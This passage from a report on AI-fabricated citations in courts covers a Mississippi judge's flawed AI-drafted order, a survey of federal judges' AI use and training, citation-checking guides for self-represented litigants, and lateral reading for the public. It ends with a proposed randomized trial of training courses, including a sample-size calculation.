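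Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to write an early draft of an order. The draft went onto the public record before the usual review. The court replaced the order within three days of its date, after the state's lawyers pointed out errors. But Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that the corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which does not exist.

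On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled a later order that had kept the law blocked, and reassigned the case to another judge. It also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court decisions, so the fabrications were not its only ground.

The replacement order is a good lesson for a judge's staff. People correcting a document tend to fix only the errors they were told about, even though those errors are evidence that nobody checked the rest. After finding one fabrication, staff should check the whole document, including names, dates, and quotations from statutes and witnesses.

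Wingate has since required a second clerk to review every draft independently, with all the cited cases printed from Westlaw and attached. Printing catches invented cases, because a clerk cannot print a judgment that does not exist. But somebody has to read the printout to catch a false quotation, and the second clerk has to open the case file to catch invented parties or declarations.

#### What judges know and use

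For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), a study led from Northwestern University, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues e-mailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. About 62% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one at least weekly. Legal research was the most common purpose, reported by 30% for themselves and 40% for their staff.

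With 112 replies, chance could move these percentages by about nine points either way. The 390 judges who did not answer are a bigger concern, since they may use AI more or less than those who did, or be less willing to discuss it. Only six appeals judges replied.

Some judges wrote that they didn't know how their staff used AI. Fifteen judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work" after reporting that they used at least one tool on the list. Jaitley and colleagues put this down to oversight or infrequent use, but some judges may also not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI. The lawyer in *Farris* similarly trusted a tool because of who sold it.

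One judge described a clerk who finished a research memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI's memo were fake. Any judge's office could repeat this exercise in an afternoon, and staff who have just researched a question are well placed to check the AI's answer.

Of the judges, 45.5% said that court administrators had offered no training, and 15.7% weren't sure. About three-quarters of those who recalled an offer had attended. Judges therefore seem willing to go, but courts offer too little training. Only one in six district judges, who run most federal trials, had attended any.

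Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) describes AI training for judges as piecemeal. The National Center for State Courts, a research and training body, offers a free module on the basics and ethics. Three judges started a consortium in early 2026 that trains judges and lets them ask each other questions, and about 350 had joined by June. A consultant at the National Center told Law360 that he knew of no state court system that required judges to take AI training. But Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* reports that New York already required all judges and staff to take an initial course and continue training afterwards.

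Official guidance mostly concerns whether judges may use AI at all. FedScoop reports that interim guidance for the American federal courts allows them to. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, describes the approach as "cautious but positive" and says that AI may support judges' decisions but not replace them. In the survey, a third of the judges allowed their staff to use AI, a fifth formally banned it, and a quarter had no official policy.

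#### What to change in the course

Judges should take the course with their whole office, because clerks do much of the research. The blind test can replace the six separate citations with a packet containing a short brief from each side, a proposed order and a few pages of the case file. The same invented case appears in both briefs and the proposed order, as happened in the dog dispute. The proposed order also quotes a witness statement that is not in the file, which people will miss if they look up only the citations. People who trust a case because both sides cite it will miss the invented one.

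Judges should study *Payne* and the Mississippi order as a pair. The false material came from a party in *Payne* and from the judge's own staff in Mississippi, but in both cases a judge's decision went out before anyone had compared it with its sources. Judges' work is easier to audit than lawyers' because orders are public and a court librarian can sample them. The results should go to the judge concerned, and any wrong order needs a public correction that leaves the original on the record. In the Mississippi case, Judge Wingate removed his original order from public view because he didn't want anyone to cite it, and the appeals judges called themselves "lucky" that the state had filed a copy.

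### People without a lawyer

Few self-represented litigants will attend a class, and many can't open the sources that a lawyer can. Liu and colleagues argue that American courts should provide free access to all reporters and official versions of opinions. Canada comes close to this with CanLII. In England and Wales, the National Archives' free Find Case Law service doesn't hold every judgment.

Liu and colleagues also want courts to update the guides they already hand to people without lawyers. These guides do not mention AI, invented cases or the penalties for citing them. A good guide would need one page on checking, which a librarian could go through with someone in 15 minutes:

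- Type the citation number into the free database named here, and check that the case that opens has the right name.
- If nothing opens, search for the names. If that fails too, take the citation to the law library at this address, because some real cases are missing from the free database.
- Find the sentence you want to rely on, and read the page around it to see who won.
- If the library can't find the case either, leave it out and explain the point in your own words.

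The library step protects people from throwing away a good argument because a free search came up empty.

Some courts instead require litigants to prove that their citations are real. In *Thornton v. Flathead County*, another of Charlotin's January entries, a federal judge in Montana ordered a self-represented man to file paper copies of the source for every authority he cited. This is a good exercise for someone near a law library, but it may amount to a ban on citing cases for someone who lives 100 miles from one. A court that makes such an order should offer to print the opinions.

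Court staff can also help at the filing counter. Liu and colleagues suggest that automated screening at filing could flag doubtful citations while people can still fix them. Such checkers often flag real cases that the free databases lack, so the message should ask the person to bring a copy of the case, without accusing them of anything.

To test the leaflet, a library could give it to half of its volunteers and ask everyone to judge whether three citations are real. One would be invented, one genuine and easy to find, and one genuine but missing from the free database. If the leaflet works, the volunteers who received it should reject the invented citation more often than the others do, without also rejecting the genuine one missing from the database more often.

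### The public: leaving the page

Readers outside the courts encounter invented experts, studies and quotations in news stories, reports and chatbot answers, and they have no single database to check them all against. The most general method is lateral reading, which means leaving a page soon after opening it and searching for what others say about its source. People usually read vertically, staying on the page and judging it by its layout, logo and tone, all of which a machine can now easily imitate.

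Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described the method in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), after watching ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. In one task, participants compared the sites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's site looks just as official. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, as did half of the historians and a fifth of the students. The fact-checkers had opened new tabs and searched for the organisations' names, while most of the others studied the pages in front of them.

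People can get better at judging sources in a few hours. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and colleagues had teachers give six 50-minute lessons in ordinary government classes. The 271 high-school students who took them improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in matched classes without the lessons. The researchers did not assign classes at random, so better teachers could explain some of the difference.

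Brief advice is less effective. *Lateral Reading and Monetary Incentives to Spot Disinformation about Science* (Panizza and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which 5,387 people judged posts on a simulated social network. Some saw a pop-up recommending the fact-checkers' techniques, and some could earn money for correct judgements. Both measures led more people to check. The money made people more accurate overall, but the pop-up did so only when they didn't already know the source. The two together worked better than either alone.

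Searching can also backfire. Aslett and colleagues (2024) found in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* that people encouraged to search for information about false news articles became about 19% more likely to rate the articles as true. Those who got poor-quality search results were the most likely to be misled. Searching for the wording of a false story tends to bring up other pages that repeat it. Anyone who searched the web for *Marriage of Twigg* and found the article on Reddit would have had the same problem.

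A lesson for the public should therefore teach people what to search for. They should look up the organisation, the expert or the original document by name, and not the claim itself. An hour is enough for three examples:

- **An expert from a well-known organisation who does not exist.** The organisation's staff list exposes this one, as with the invented specialists from the Electronic Frontier Foundation.
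- **A real report that does not contain the figure attributed to it.** People have to open the report and search for the number, because everything they read about the report elsewhere will confirm that it is genuine.
- **A true story that sounds invented.** A California court really did uphold an order about a dog that relied on a case that never existed, and people can confirm this from the court's own opinion.

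The third example is meant to keep people from concluding that surprising stories are false, which would make them worse readers than they were before the class.

### How such courses go wrong

Organisers usually judge a course by a form that people fill in at the end, which measures how much they enjoyed it and how much they think they learned. Both can be misleading. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) taught Harvard physics students the same material by polished lecture or by active problem-solving. The students learned more from the problem-solving but felt that they had learned less. A class that leads lawyers to accept a false quotation and then corrects them will probably get worse ratings than an amusing talk about *Mata*. High ratings with no improvement in test scores six weeks later suggest that people enjoyed the course but learned little from it.

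If a test includes only fabricated authorities, people can pass it by distrusting everything. After the course, some may then accuse opponents of inventing cases that turn out to be real.

When a one-off session fails, the failure is harder to notice, because everyone passes the quiz at the end and nobody tests them again. If scores fall steeply on the delayed test, a short practice reminder about ten days after the class is an easy first remedy. If people do well on the delayed test but badly in the audit, they know how to check but aren't doing it. More teaching will not help much then, and the organisation should look at deadlines, access to databases and whether anyone asks to see the signing sheet.

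Ridicule teaches people to hide mistakes. In the 1990s the management researcher Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in hospital wards and found that the better-led wards reported more of them. She concluded that staff there were more willing to admit errors. When a class laughs at a named lawyer, its members learn what colleagues would say about them, and fewer are likely to come forward when they find a fake in their own filing. After a good course, self-reported errors should rise for a while. If managers treat that rise as a failure, people will soon report fewer.

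Speakers who describe their own mistakes avoid the problem, provided they speak willingly. In *Hodges v. Meridian Waste* (January 2026), also in Charlotin's list, a Florida court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,000 and to talk to bar associations or law students about the experience. Students will learn something from such a talk, but a reluctant speaker may give them the safest version of events.

### The trial nobody has run

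To test whether real failure cases teach people to catch new fabrications, researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups. The first would take the course with cases and feedback. The second would spend the same two and a half hours on rules alone, covering the professional duties, the list of checks and a demonstration of each. The third would get no training until the study ended. Everyone would be offered the course in the end, which would also make recruiting easier.

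Six weeks later, everyone has a week to turn the same rough draft from a colleague into a finished memo, using whatever tools they like. The draft has 12 citations, including one invented case and one real case with an invented quotation. The instructions don't mention checking. The main outcome is whether at least one of the two fabrications remains in the submitted memo. The scorers don't know which group each memo came from.

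Researchers would also count how many of the ten genuine citations people deleted. Otherwise, a group that had learned only to distrust drafts could get the best score by deleting every citation. Researchers should also record results for the two fabrications separately, because a course might teach people to look up cases without making them better at reading them.

The number of people needed depends on the rates the researchers expect. Suppose that a fabrication survives in 40% of memos from untrained people and that the course brings this down to 25%. That is close to the fall that Li and colleagues saw in the share of their high-school students who submitted a non-existent source. The usual formula for the number in each group is

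*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and *p̄* is their average, 32.5%. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The part in square brackets comes to 1.30 + 0.55 = 1.85. Squaring that gives about 3.42, and dividing by 0.15² (0.0225) gives 152 people in each group, or 456 in all.

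Several things increase the number of people needed in each group. If a fifth of participants drop out, the researchers have to recruit 190 per group. If they compare all three groups with each other and keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, they need 203 per group before dropouts. If they assign whole classes of 20 instead of individuals, people in the same class will resemble each other, and even a slight resemblance (a correlation of 0.05) nearly doubles the number needed, to 297 per group.

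The most important comparison for teaching from cases is with teaching the rules alone, and it is also the most expensive to test. Rules alone will probably do some good. If they brought the rate down to 32%, the researchers would need about 650 people in each group to distinguish that from the case course's 25%. A trial with 152 people per group could show that the course beats no training, but it would probably not show whether the cases add any benefit beyond the rules.

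Comparing the three groups also can't separate the effect of the stories from the effect of the feedback, because the same people get both. A fourth group could practise on the same citations with the same corrections, but without the stories about Schwartz, Farris and others. If that group did as well as the one with the stories, teachers could drop the stories and spend the time on more practice.

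People who know they are in a study about fabrication will check more carefully than usual, so the memo should be part of something they would do anyway, such as a law school writing course or a firm's training for new lawyers. Participants should consent in general terms at the start to researchers examining their work, and get a full explanation once everyone has finished. The researchers should also count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who skipped the class. Leaving them out would make the course look better than it is, because people who attend were probably more careful to begin with.
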